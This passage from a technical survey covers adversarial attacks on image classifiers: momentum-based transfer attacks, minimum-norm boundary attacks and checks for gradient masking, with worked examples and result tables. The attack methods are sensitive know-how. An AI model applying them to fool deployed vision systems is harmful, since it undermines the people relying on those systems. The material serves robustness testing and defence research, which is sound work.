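The best decay depends on what the attack is for. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 on the Inception v3 network and found that the images fooled other networks most often at about μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the scaled gradients. Above 1, older gradients have more weight than newer ones. At μ = 2, if a pixel's gradients are all of similar size, the first outweighs all the later ones combined, so the attack is close to FGSM.

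### Results on the attacked network and on others

In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues attacked four ordinary ImageNet networks with an L-infinity budget of 16 brightness levels, μ = 1 and ten steps for the iterated attacks. They used 1,000 images that all the networks they tested classified correctly. On Inception v3, MI-FGSM and iterated FGSM both had a 100% success rate. When they tested the images altered for Inception v3 on Inception v4, the success rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for iterated FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM.

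The other three source networks gave similar results. The transfer columns give the average success rate, in percent, on the other three networks in the table.

| Attacked network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | MI-FGSM | FGSM, transfer | Iterated FGSM, transfer | MI-FGSM, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 19.6 | 44.1 |
| Inception v4 | 61.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 28.8 | 26.6 | 55.6 |
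| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 28.8 | 27.1 | 60.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 49.1 |

Dong and colleagues argue that momentum helps an attack escape poor local maxima of the loss. The table is strong evidence that momentum improves transfer, but it cannot show whether momentum crosses boundaries that plain iterated steps miss. Iterated FGSM already fooled the attacked network on at least 98.6% of images, which left almost no room for improvement, and MI-FGSM did no better on any of the four networks.

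Momentum also improves transfer when the attack doesn't use the sign function. In an L2 version of the experiment, images made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 39.9% of the time without momentum and 67.6% with it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, repeated the comparison on newer target networks, with the same budget and number of steps and with ResNet-50 as the source. Momentum raised the success rate on ResNet-50 only from 99.6% to 99.9%. The average success rate on seven other ordinary networks, including four that use transformer designs, rose from 19.6% to 34.3%, but the rate on an adversarially trained network rose only from 39.7% to 40.6%.

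### Why momentum improves transfer

Dong and colleagues suggest that each network has small wrong-label regions that others lack, and that iterated FGSM easily gets trapped in them. Momentum would steady the steps and carry the image past these regions, into areas that several networks misclassify. They found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. This supports the claim that momentum steadies the steps, but they did not check where the attacks ended up.

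They also mention a simpler possibility, that momentum produces larger changes in the L2 norm. This effect can be large even when the gradients carry no information. If a pixel's gradient is random at every step, momentum of μ = 1 raises the pixel's typical total change after ten steps of ε/10 from 0.32ε to 0.74ε, because a running sum of random numbers tends to stay on one side of zero for long stretches. The attack with momentum therefore makes much larger changes within the same L-infinity limit.

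Results for another attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues suggest that size explains part of the gain. VA-I-FGSM, a variant of iterated FGSM, takes longer steps and lets the image exceed the budget along the way. It averaged 25.9% on the same seven networks, an improvement a little under half as large as the one from momentum. However, it also uses gradients from other classes, so the longer steps may not explain all of its improvement. A cleaner test would compare attacks with and without momentum after scaling their changes to the same L2 length.

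### Nesterov's look-ahead

Nesterov's version of momentum computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated direction is about to take the attack, so that it can react to a turn sooner. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, built this into MI-FGSM and called the result NI-FGSM. Before each update, the attack computes a temporary point,

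x′ₜ = xₜ + αμgₜ

The method takes the gradient at the look-ahead point x′ₜ, adds it to the running sum as before, and makes the sign step from xₜ. In the one-pixel example, looking ahead by one full step makes the pixel turn back at 0.2 instead of 0.3.

As printed, though, the formula gives almost no look-ahead. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values, and the absolute entries of each scaled gradient add up to 1. Even before the tenth step, the look-ahead averages less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness level per value. The experiments presumably divide the gradient by the average of its absolute entries instead of their sum. This makes no difference to MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of g, but it makes the look-ahead about 268,000 times longer. If the gradients stay steady, the look-ahead before the tenth step then averages about 14 brightness levels, although the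 step is only 1.6. That is much further than in Nesterov's method, so any benefit may come from sampling the gradient over a wider area.

Lin and colleagues found that NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM for the same number of steps, which they varied from 4 to 16. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, NI-FGSM's success rate averaged 37.6% on the seven other networks, compared with 34.3% for MI-FGSM. The look-ahead added about 3 percentage points to the 15 that ordinary momentum had gained. On the attacked network, the success rate rose from 99.9% to 100%.

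### Momentum in tests of robust networks

Auto-PGD uses a much shorter memory. Croce and Hein first compute an ordinary projected step, from xₜ to a point zₜ₊₁, and then combine it with the previous move:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75(zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

This method averages the actual moves instead of the gradients. The averaging comes after taking the sign, so the length of a move can vary. Away from the edge of the budget, repeated steps in one direction keep their full length, while alternating steps shrink to 0.6 of that length. When the gradient at a pixel changes sign, the pixel's direction of change reverses immediately, because 0.75 of the new step outweighs 0.25 of the old move.

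The varying lengths also help the attack settle. In the one-pixel example, Auto-PGD's momentum with a fixed step of 0.1 takes the pixel to about 0.116. This is 0.014 from the maximum, about twice as close as plain sign steps ever get.

Croce and Hein tested this momentum without Auto-PGD's step-size schedule on 43 robust networks. Unlike the undefended networks above, most of these leave an attack room to improve. With cross-entropy and a fixed step of ε/4, momentum lowered robust accuracy on 30 networks, raised it on seven and made no difference on six. The average reduction was 0.18 points overall, about 0.5 on the nine MNIST networks and about 0.1 on the CIFAR and ImageNet networks. No network's robust accuracy fell by more than 1.2 points.

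The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for four of the networks.

| Network | ε/4, no momentum | ε/4, momentum | 2ε, no momentum | 2ε, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.83 | 44.81 | 46.46 | 44.99 |
| Shafahi, CIFAR-10 | 45.60 | 44.50 | 48.83 | 47.07 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.88 | 90.29 | 91.97 | 91.03 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.10 | 69.06 | 61.03 | 67.71 |

Momentum mattered more when the steps were too long. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 network, it recovered most of what the attack had lost by using steps of 2ε, probably because it shortens alternating moves. On the Wang and Zhang network, it weakened the attack, probably for the same reason. Steps of 2ε worked there by jumping between corners of the box, and momentum shortened the jumps.

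Some boundary crossings therefore depend on momentum, but they are rare on robust networks when the step size is reasonable. These tests cover only Auto-PGD's short-memory momentum, so they do not show how MI-FGSM with μ = 1 would perform on the same networks.

Momentum can also weaken an attack that has full access to the model. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compares PGD with Frank–Wolfe attacks on three types of model and two data sets. A Frank–Wolfe attack finds the allowed point that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it, so it needs no projection. The plain version lowered accuracy more than both PGD and the version with momentum on every model and data set. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the more elaborate versions changed too few pixels.

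### The trade between attack strength and transfer

With more steps, an attack can keep improving against the network it was run on while its images transfer less well to other networks. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from 1 to 10 on Inception v3, transfer from iterated FGSM gradually fell, while transfer from MI-FGSM stayed high. They compare the decline to overfitting, with the attacked network as the training data and the other networks as the new data. Momentum delays this decline but does not prevent it. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao and colleagues ran up to 20 steps and found that transfer from MI-FGSM eventually fell too.

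An attack that uses momentum does not necessarily transfer well to other models. In the same study, AutoAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images, but only 13.9% of its adversarial images fooled Inception v3, a lower rate than for iterated FGSM and less than half the rate for MI-FGSM. Auto-PGD's short memory may be one reason, though AutoAttack also differs in its losses and includes other kinds of attack.

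Some newer methods transfer better to other networks but are weaker against the source network. DeCoWA, which warps the image before computing each gradient, fooled ResNet-50 on 92.6% of images in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The same images fooled VGG-16, a network the attack had never used, 98.7% of the time.

A more direct way to avoid overfitting to one network is to attack several at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and tested the resulting images on Inception v3, which was not one of the three. Iterated FGSM succeeded on 72.1% of images and MI-FGSM on 87.9%. Entries based on MI-FGSM with averaged logits won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

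Even a strong transfer attack is a poor way to measure robustness when the tester can compute the target's gradients. MI-FGSM images made on Inception v3 reduced Inception v4's accuracy to 51.2%. Ten plain iterated steps with the same budget and direct access to Inception v4 reduced it to 0.1%.

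## Finding the nearest point on the boundary

A fixed-budget attack can stop once the label changes, but an attack that measures distance to the boundary needs a second stage. The first misclassified point it finds is usually further from the original input than necessary, so the second stage shrinks the perturbation while keeping the input misclassified. DeepFool lacks this stage, which is one reason it overestimates the distance.

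The extra work lets a tester calculate robust accuracy at different budgets without running the attack again for each one. Suppose the shortest changes for five correctly classified images have lengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 1. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason to prefer minimum-norm attacks.

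### Two conditions for a nearest point

The second stage needs a way to recognise a short change. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, the later version of *Revisiting DeepFool*, give two conditions that the smallest L2 change δ must meet:

1. The altered image lies on the boundary, so m(x + δ) = 0.
2. The change is perpendicular to the boundary at that point, so δ is parallel to the gradient ∇m(x + δ).

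Suppose an image is at the origin and the boundary is flat, at height v = 1. The point (0, 1.3) fails the first condition because it is past the boundary, and shortening the change to (0, 1) fixes this. The point (1, 1) is on the boundary but fails the second condition. It is 1.41 from the image, and any shorter change in the same direction leaves the label correct, so the attack must change direction to find a smaller change.

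A point can meet both conditions without being the nearest. In the earlier example with margin 1 − v − 2u², the point (0, 1) meets both, but other boundary points are only 0.66 from the origin. All the methods below search locally and can end at such a point, so restarts are useful here too.

Pixel limits weaken the second condition. A black pixel cannot get darker, so only the pixels free to change have to follow the gradient. Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or white, so the cosine can stay below 1 even at the nearest point. Under the L-infinity norm, the condition requires every pixel with a non-zero gradient to have changed by the same amount, in the direction opposite to its gradient's sign, unless it has hit a limit.

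### A penalty on size

The oldest strategy adds the size of the change to the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed the best-known version. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second pushes it towards the boundary and becomes zero once the image is misclassified. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier used a similar sum with cross-entropy in place of the margin.

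Carlini and Wagner's attack became a standard test after it broke defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities from a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their attack fooled the distilled networks on every image.

The constant c is hard to choose. Suppose the margin at distance t along a straight path is 1 − t, so the boundary is at t = 1. Before the boundary, the image feels a pull of 2t inwards and a push of c outwards. Past the boundary, only the pull remains. With a raw gradient step size of 0.05, the result depends on c as follows:

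- If c = 1, the two forces balance at t = 0.5, and the label never changes.
- If c = 4, the image alternates between about 0.95 and 1.05.
- If c = 20, the image jumps from 0.95 to 1.86, drifts back through 1.67, 1.50, 1.35, 1.22 and 1.10 to 0.99, and then jumps out again.

The real attack uses the Adam optimiser, which changes the size of these swings but not their cause. Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the classification term vanishes, the size term pulls the image back, and the image oscillates around the boundary.

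In general, if the margin falls at an average rate s and the boundary is at distance d, then c has to exceed 2d/s. The attacker knows neither d nor s in advance. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values, which fits the formula, since their boundaries are further away.

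The attack therefore searches over c separately for each image. A common setting tries nine values of c, with up to 10,000 steps for each. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs this way.

### A radius that grows and shrinks

To avoid choosing c, Rony and colleagues control the size of the change directly. Their decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) repeats these steps:

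1. Take a step along the normalised gradient of cross-entropy.
2. Reduce the radius by 5% if the previous image was misclassified, or increase it by 5% if it was not.
3. Rescale the whole change to the new radius, clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to 256 brightness levels.

Suppose the change already points straight at the nearest boundary point, which is 0.93 away, and the current radius is 1.

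| Radius | Label | Next change in radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | −5% |
| 0.95 | wrong | −5% |
| 0.9025 | right | +5% |
| 0.948 | wrong | −5% |
| 0.900 | right | +5% |

DDN also crosses the boundary repeatedly, but each decrease and increase together multiply the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, or 1 − γ² for a fractional change of γ. The successful radii therefore fall slowly, from 0.948 to 0.945 to 0.943. Fourteen changes after 0.948, the radius is 0.931, about 0.1% beyond the boundary. DDN returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found.

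Gradient steps turn the change to the image towards the perpendicular to the boundary. For example, with the image at the origin and a flat boundary at v = 1, the point (1, 1.05) is 1.45 from the image. A gradient step of 0.1 moves it to (1, 1.15), and rescaling the change to a length of 1.38 gives (0.90, 1.04). The angle between the change and the shortest path to the boundary falls from 43.6° to 41.0°. Once the change is parallel to the gradient, further steps don't turn it.

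The table gives the median L2 distance for ordinary networks in the tests by Rony and colleagues, with the number of gradients per image in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.41 (54,007) | 0.145 (36,009) | 0.398 (21,309) |
| DeepFool | 2.29 (98) | 0.150 (25) | 0.266 (41) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.45 (100) | 0.133 (100) | 0.323 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.43 (1,000) | 0.132 (1,000) | 0.319 (1,000) |

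DDN comes within 3% of the Carlini–Wagner distance on MNIST and finds shorter distances on the other two data sets, while computing a few hundred times fewer gradients. On ImageNet, DeepFool's median distance is even lower than DDN's, but their means are about the same.

Rounding may explain part of DeepFool's lead on ImageNet, because the DDN images in this comparison are rounded to whole brightness levels. A change of length 0.32, spread evenly over the 268,000 values of a 299 by 299 colour image, would alter each value by 0.16 of a level, and rounding would erase it. DDN has the harder task of finding a change that survives rounding.

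### Shrinking the changes over time

DDN's fixed 5% also makes for a slow start. From a radius of 1, it needs about 40 reductions to reach 0.13, the typical distance on CIFAR-10. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues avoids this by using DeepFool's estimate. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius to

ε = ‖δ‖ + m / ‖∇m‖

where the gradient's norm is the one that matches the norm of the change, such as L1 for L-infinity. After the first success, the radius shrinks and grows as in DDN, but by a fraction γ that follows a cosine curve:

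γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

Here k is the current step and K is the total number of steps. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) lists 5% as the starting fraction. If the fraction falls to zero by the end of the run, it is 2.5% halfway through and 0.7% after three quarters of the steps. With the boundary at 0.93, each step at that point changes the radius by less than 0.01.

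FMN also differs from DDN in that it projects the change only when it is longer than the radius, while DDN always stretches or shrinks it to the exact radius. FMN can therefore search inside the radius and work with the L1 and L-infinity norms and with L0, the number of altered values. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a version that starts with an unlimited radius, so nothing restricts the first steps.

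The user still has to choose the number of steps. On a robust MNIST network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that FMN produced adversarial examples for 89% of images with 1,000 steps but for only 68% with 100. On the same network, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on under 5% of images after 90,000 gradient computations.

### Moving along the boundary

Shrinking the radius moves the perturbed image towards the original, which often takes it out of the wrong-label region. For example, with the boundary at v = 1, shrinking the change that produced the earlier point (1, 1.05) to 80% of its length gives (0.80, 0.84), which is correctly classified. The boundary projection attack of Zhang and colleagues instead moves the point parallel to the boundary, to (0.49, 1.05), which is also 1.16 from the original but still misclassified.

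Boundary projection has two stages:

1. Take normalised gradient steps of increasing length until the label changes.
2. If the label is wrong, set a shorter target distance and move at right angles to the gradient until the image reaches it, or gets as close to it as this direction allows. If the label is right, set a longer target distance and move along the gradient to reach it.

The target distances approach the current distance during the run, so the moves get smaller.

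A step at right angles to the gradient follows the boundary's tangent plane. If the boundary bends away from the image, this plane runs through the correct-label side, so a long step can restore the correct label, and the attack then has to move outwards again. If the boundary bends towards the image, the plane lies on the wrong-label side, so the label stays wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared boundary projection (BP) with DDN. The table shows the mean L2 distance over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

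| Data set | DDN, 20 gradients | BP, 20 gradients | DDN, 100 gradients | BP, 100 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 (82%) | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.49 (97%) | 0.21 | 0.30 (97%) |
| ImageNet | 1.18 (99%) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The results for 20 gradients are unfair to DDN because Zhang and colleagues kept its default setting, which changes the radius by 5% at each step. Twenty reductions of 5% shrink a radius of 1 only to 0.36, so DDN was unlikely to reach the distance of 0.21 that it found on CIFAR-10 with 100 gradients. Rony and colleagues chose 5% for runs of 100 steps, so that the radius could fall to the equivalent of changing a single pixel by about one and a half brightness levels. The same formula gives about 23% for 20 steps. With 100 gradients, where the default is appropriate, BP was clearly better on ImageNet and DDN on CIFAR-10.

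Some of BP's advantage on ImageNet comes from how it rounds pixel values. With 100 gradients, its mean distance was 1.43 when it rounded only at the end and 0.32 when it rounded after every step, which let later steps correct the rounding error. Adjusting each step's length to allow for rounding reduced the distance further, to 0.28.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, also follow the boundary, but they approach it from the other side. Their attack starts from the closest image in the data that the network puts in a different class. A search of up to ten halvings finds the boundary between the two images. The attack then repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem, choosing the step that

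- brings the image as close as possible to the original,
- stays on the linearised boundary,
- respects the pixel limits, and
- is no longer than a set limit, called the trust region.

The attack therefore computes its gradients near the boundary, where Brendel and colleagues expect them to be most reliable. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the attack had a median distance of 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. On their CIFAR-10 network, the three attacks were almost equal, at 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75. The attack usually came close to its final distance within 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred.

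These figures are the best of many settings and five runs for each image. With one setting and one run, the new attack and Carlini–Wagner both did 15 to 19% worse. Settings also matter when comparing results between papers. On what appears to be the same MNIST network, Rony and colleagues measured medians of 2.11 for Carlini–Wagner and 1.90 for DDN, so Carlini–Wagner did much better in their tests than in these, and DDN did worse.

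### Projection biased towards the original image

DeepFool always moves to the linearised boundary from its current point, so nothing draws it back to the original image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, add such a pull. Their attack, FAB, repeats these steps:

1. Linearise the logits at the current point and choose the wrong class whose boundary appears nearest.
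2. Find the closest point on that linearised boundary to the current point, and the closest one to the original image, both within the pixel limits.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, giving the second a weight of at most 0.1, and go about 5% further to make a crossing more likely.
4. If the label is now wrong, save the point if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original image.

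With a flat boundary at v = 1 and a current point of (1, 0.9), the two projections are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The second gets a weight of 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.09, so the move ends at (0.91, 1.01). This point is misclassified, so the attack moves back to (0.82, 0.91). After ten such rounds, the sideways distance is 0.14. Without the bias towards the original, the move back alone would have reduced it to 0.35.

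Croce and Hein's attack ends with a short search along the line between the adversarial image and the original, using the margins at both ends to estimate where the boundary is. If the margin is 1.0 at the original and −0.2 at a distance of 1.1, linear interpolation puts the boundary at 1.1 × 1.0/1.2 = 0.92. The attack checks the label there and repeats, for three steps in total. Their printed formula has a wrong sign in the denominator and would move the point farther from the original in this example.

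FAB has no step size, and multiplying the logits by a constant does not affect it. On a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, the cross-entropy loss made PGD stall at 90.2% robust accuracy, while FAB reduced robust accuracy to 0.3%. PGD got no lower than 2.5%, even when the logits were divided by a million.

Across 30 combinations of network and L2 budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mean robust accuracy was 35.6% under FAB, 44.9% under PGD, 45.1% under Carlini–Wagner and 56.1% under DeepFool. FAB and PGD had 100 restarts each. Much of the gap between FAB and PGD probably comes from an MNIST network on which PGD's gradients fail. With L-infinity budgets, FAB's lead over PGD was only 0.6 points, and on a subset of ImageNet, PGD was stronger by 0.9 points in L-infinity and 1.5 in L2. FAB was faster, though. On CIFAR-10, it took 12,093 seconds to cover every budget, while PGD took 31,900 seconds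 to cover five.

### Alternating two corrections in SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool corrects one condition at a time:

1. Take DeepFool steps until the label changes.
2. Compute the margin's gradient w at that point and replace the change δ with its projection onto w, which is (δ·w / ‖w‖₂²) w.
3. If the label is right again, return to the first step. Otherwise stop.

The earlier parabola, with margin 1 − v + u²/4, bends away from the image. If DeepFool has reached the boundary at (1, 1.25), 1.60 from the image, the projection leads to (−0.30, 0.60). Further DeepFool steps return to the boundary at (−0.24, 1.01), 1.04 from the image. The next round ends at (0.11, 1.00), 1.01 away.

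Close to the nearest point, each round multiplies the sideways error by about κd, the curvature times the distance, which is −0.5 here. The method therefore converges quickly on a nearly flat boundary but can fail if κd is below −1. With κ = −2 and d = 1, it eventually alternates between (0.20, 1.04) and (−0.20, 1.04), which are about 6% farther from the original image than the nearest point is. On the same boundary, FAB would roughly halve the sideways error in each round, because its small weight on the projection of the original image damps the oscillation.

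The stopping rule matters when the boundary bends towards the image. With κ = 0.5, suppose DeepFool returns the point (1, 0.75), which is 1.25 from the image. Projecting the image onto the boundary's tangent plane at that point gives (0.5, 1), which is 1.12 away. The tangent plane lies on the wrong-label side of the boundary, so the new point is still misclassified and the algorithm stops after one round. A line search would shorten the change to 1.06, which is still 6% more than necessary.

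Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested how often to alternate the two corrections on a CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Median L2 distance | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 |
| 1 DeepFool step, then 1 projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| 1 DeepFool step, then 3 projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| 3 DeepFool steps, then 1 projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| DeepFool until the label changes, then 1 projection | 0.10 | 32 |

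The last version, called SuperDeepFool, shortens the median change by a third but uses a little over twice as many gradients. Repeating the projection is less effective, probably because each projection shortens the change and can undo progress towards the boundary.

The directions also improve, with the average cosine between the change and the gradient at its end point rising from 0.14 to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on WRN-28-10. A cosine of 0.80 is still an angle of 37°, so many of these changes are probably not the shortest possible, even allowing for pixel limits.

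### How the strategies compare

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also compared most of these attacks on the same networks. The table gives median L2 distances, with the number of gradients computed per image in brackets. ALMA is based on Lagrange's method for constrained problems.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
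| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

FMN, FAB, ALMA and SuperDeepFool find changes of nearly the same length, so they differ mainly in how much computation they need. The gradient counts are only a rough guide to this. On the robust MNIST network, 1,000 FAB iterations count as 10,000 gradients, one per class in each iteration, but FAB's count on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, is 100.

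More computation can still pay off. On that MNIST network, SuperDeepFool's median with 52 gradients was 1.37, about 9% longer than ALMA's with 1,000.

Minimum-norm attacks can also speed up tests with a fixed perturbation budget. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced a targeted APGD attack in AutoAttack with SuperDeepFool and tested six robust CIFAR-10 networks with an L2 budget of 0.5. The new set of attacks needed 23 to 65% fewer gradients. Measured robust accuracy fell by about 4 points on two networks and rose by 0.8 on another, so the two sets are not interchangeable, although the researchers describe their results as similar.

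Every distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out, so a tester can run several attacks and keep the smallest result for each image. When Rony and colleagues did this with Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and DDN on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the median distance was 1.83, compared with 1.90 for DDN alone.

### Finding the boundary from labels alone

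A tester who sees only the predicted label can find the boundary by binary search. The search takes the original image and any misclassified one, checks the label halfway between them, and keeps the half whose ends have different labels. Ten checks narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original length. However, the search finds only one crossing, which may not be the nearest. If the label is wrong between 20% and 40% of the way to the misclassified image and again beyond 80%, the halfway point is correctly classified, so the search discards the nearer half and finds the crossing at 80% instead of the one at 20%.

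*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) mixes random noise into the image until the label changes, then uses binary search to move back to the boundary. There it tries tiny random changes, reverses those that give the right label, and averages them all. The average is roughly perpendicular to the boundary and points into the wrong-label region. The attack steps in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, then uses binary search again to move back towards the original image. Each round turns the overall change to the image towards the perpendicular. The first round tries about 100 random changes, and later rounds try more to make the estimate more accurate. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the median L2 distance was 0.56 after 1,000 label queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. Newer label-only attacks such as *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based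 Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still estimate the perpendicular by sampling labels around a boundary point.

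## Checking whether the search failed or the model is robust

Robust accuracy counts every correctly labelled image on which the attack failed, whatever the reason. To tell a robust model from a failed search, a tester has to look at how the attack failed and then try attacks that don't share its weaknesses.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients if they are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The Atzmon network is an example, since its large logits made the cross-entropy gradient round to zero.

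Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, all supposed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that follows directly from a defence's design. They describe three types and a way around each:

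- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some component has no useful derivative, such as a filter that rounds pixel values. The attack runs the image through the whole network but treats the filter as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence is random. Averaging the gradient over many runs gives a usable direction.
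- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that passes the image through a network many times. The attack rewrites the image in terms of other variables that avoid the long computation.

These methods reduced the accuracy of four defences to 0% and of two more to 5% and 9%. A seventh kept 55% accuracy. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47%.

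The paper also lists warning signs of masking, which Carlini and colleagues expanded into a checklist the following year. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations, but they warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) mention 13 later defences whose designers still overestimated their robustness.

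### Watching the attack run

A tester should first run the attack on an undefended network, where robust accuracy should fall to about 0%. If it doesn't, the attack code or its settings are at fault. The tester should then plot the loss and the margin at every attack step for a few images on which the attack failed to fool the defended network.

| What the plot shows | Likely fault | What to try |
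|---|---|---|
| Loss and margin stay exactly level | The gradient is zero | Margin loss or smaller logits |
| Loss goes up and down without a new maximum | The steps are too long | Shorter steps |
| Loss is still rising at the end | The steps are too short or too few | More iterations |
| Loss rises but the margin hardly falls | The loss is a poor guide to the label | Margin loss, one wrong class at a time |
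| Margin drops below zero and recovers | The attack left an adversarial example | Saving the best point |

A loss that rises and then levels off smoothly is harder to interpret, because the attack may have found either the highest loss within the budget or only a local peak.

The tester then varies the step size and the number of iterations. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the iterations and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. For a budget of 8/255, they say attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though they know of a case that needed a million. The step size should stay fixed during this test instead of shrinking as ε/T, where T is the number of iterations. The test can't detect a zero gradient, because the extra steps don't move the input.

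The tester should also confirm that the attack returns the best point it visited, meaning the one with the lowest margin rather than the highest cross-entropy. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point instead. On one defence, this hid adversarial examples for 23% of the images. *AttackBench* solves this problem for any attack by wrapping the network in code that records the best adversarial example found. If the network's output is random, the tester should check the saved point several times, since a single wrong label may be due to chance.

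### Varying the length and the budget

To find out whether the attack stepped past a region that the model mislabels, the tester scales down the final perturbation and checks the model's label at several smaller sizes. Kim and colleagues do the same to measure distortion.

Next, the tester increases the budget. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so true robust accuracy can't rise. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack is flawed, perhaps because its step size grew too large along with the budget. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is getting stuck before it reaches the boundary.

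For some budgets, the tester knows how far accuracy must fall. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. The network gives that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. With a budget of 1, as in the earlier example from election systems, accuracy should be 0%. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for the L2 norm on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so the median distance to the boundary must also be less than 9.

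### Changing the loss, the start and the kind of search

Changing the loss can reveal attack failures that more iterations can't. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, Auto-PGD left a network trained with defensive distillation at 99% robust accuracy using cross-entropy, but at 0% using DLR. On a defence that uses detectors to reject suspicious images, cross-entropy was the more effective loss, leaving 3% robust accuracy compared with 68% for DLR. Testing with either loss alone would have badly overestimated the robustness of one of these defences.

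Random restarts help when the loss has many local peaks. If each new start finds adversarial examples for images that earlier starts missed, the search is incomplete and needs more restarts. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten starts has worked well in earlier research. Restarts help little when the gradient is zero everywhere within the perturbation budget.

The last check is to run an attack that doesn't use gradients. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without gradients can, so the gradient attack should be at least as good on nearly every image. If it isn't, the model is probably masking its gradients. Comparing the attacks image by image is better than comparing averages, because two attacks can have equal success rates but succeed on different images.

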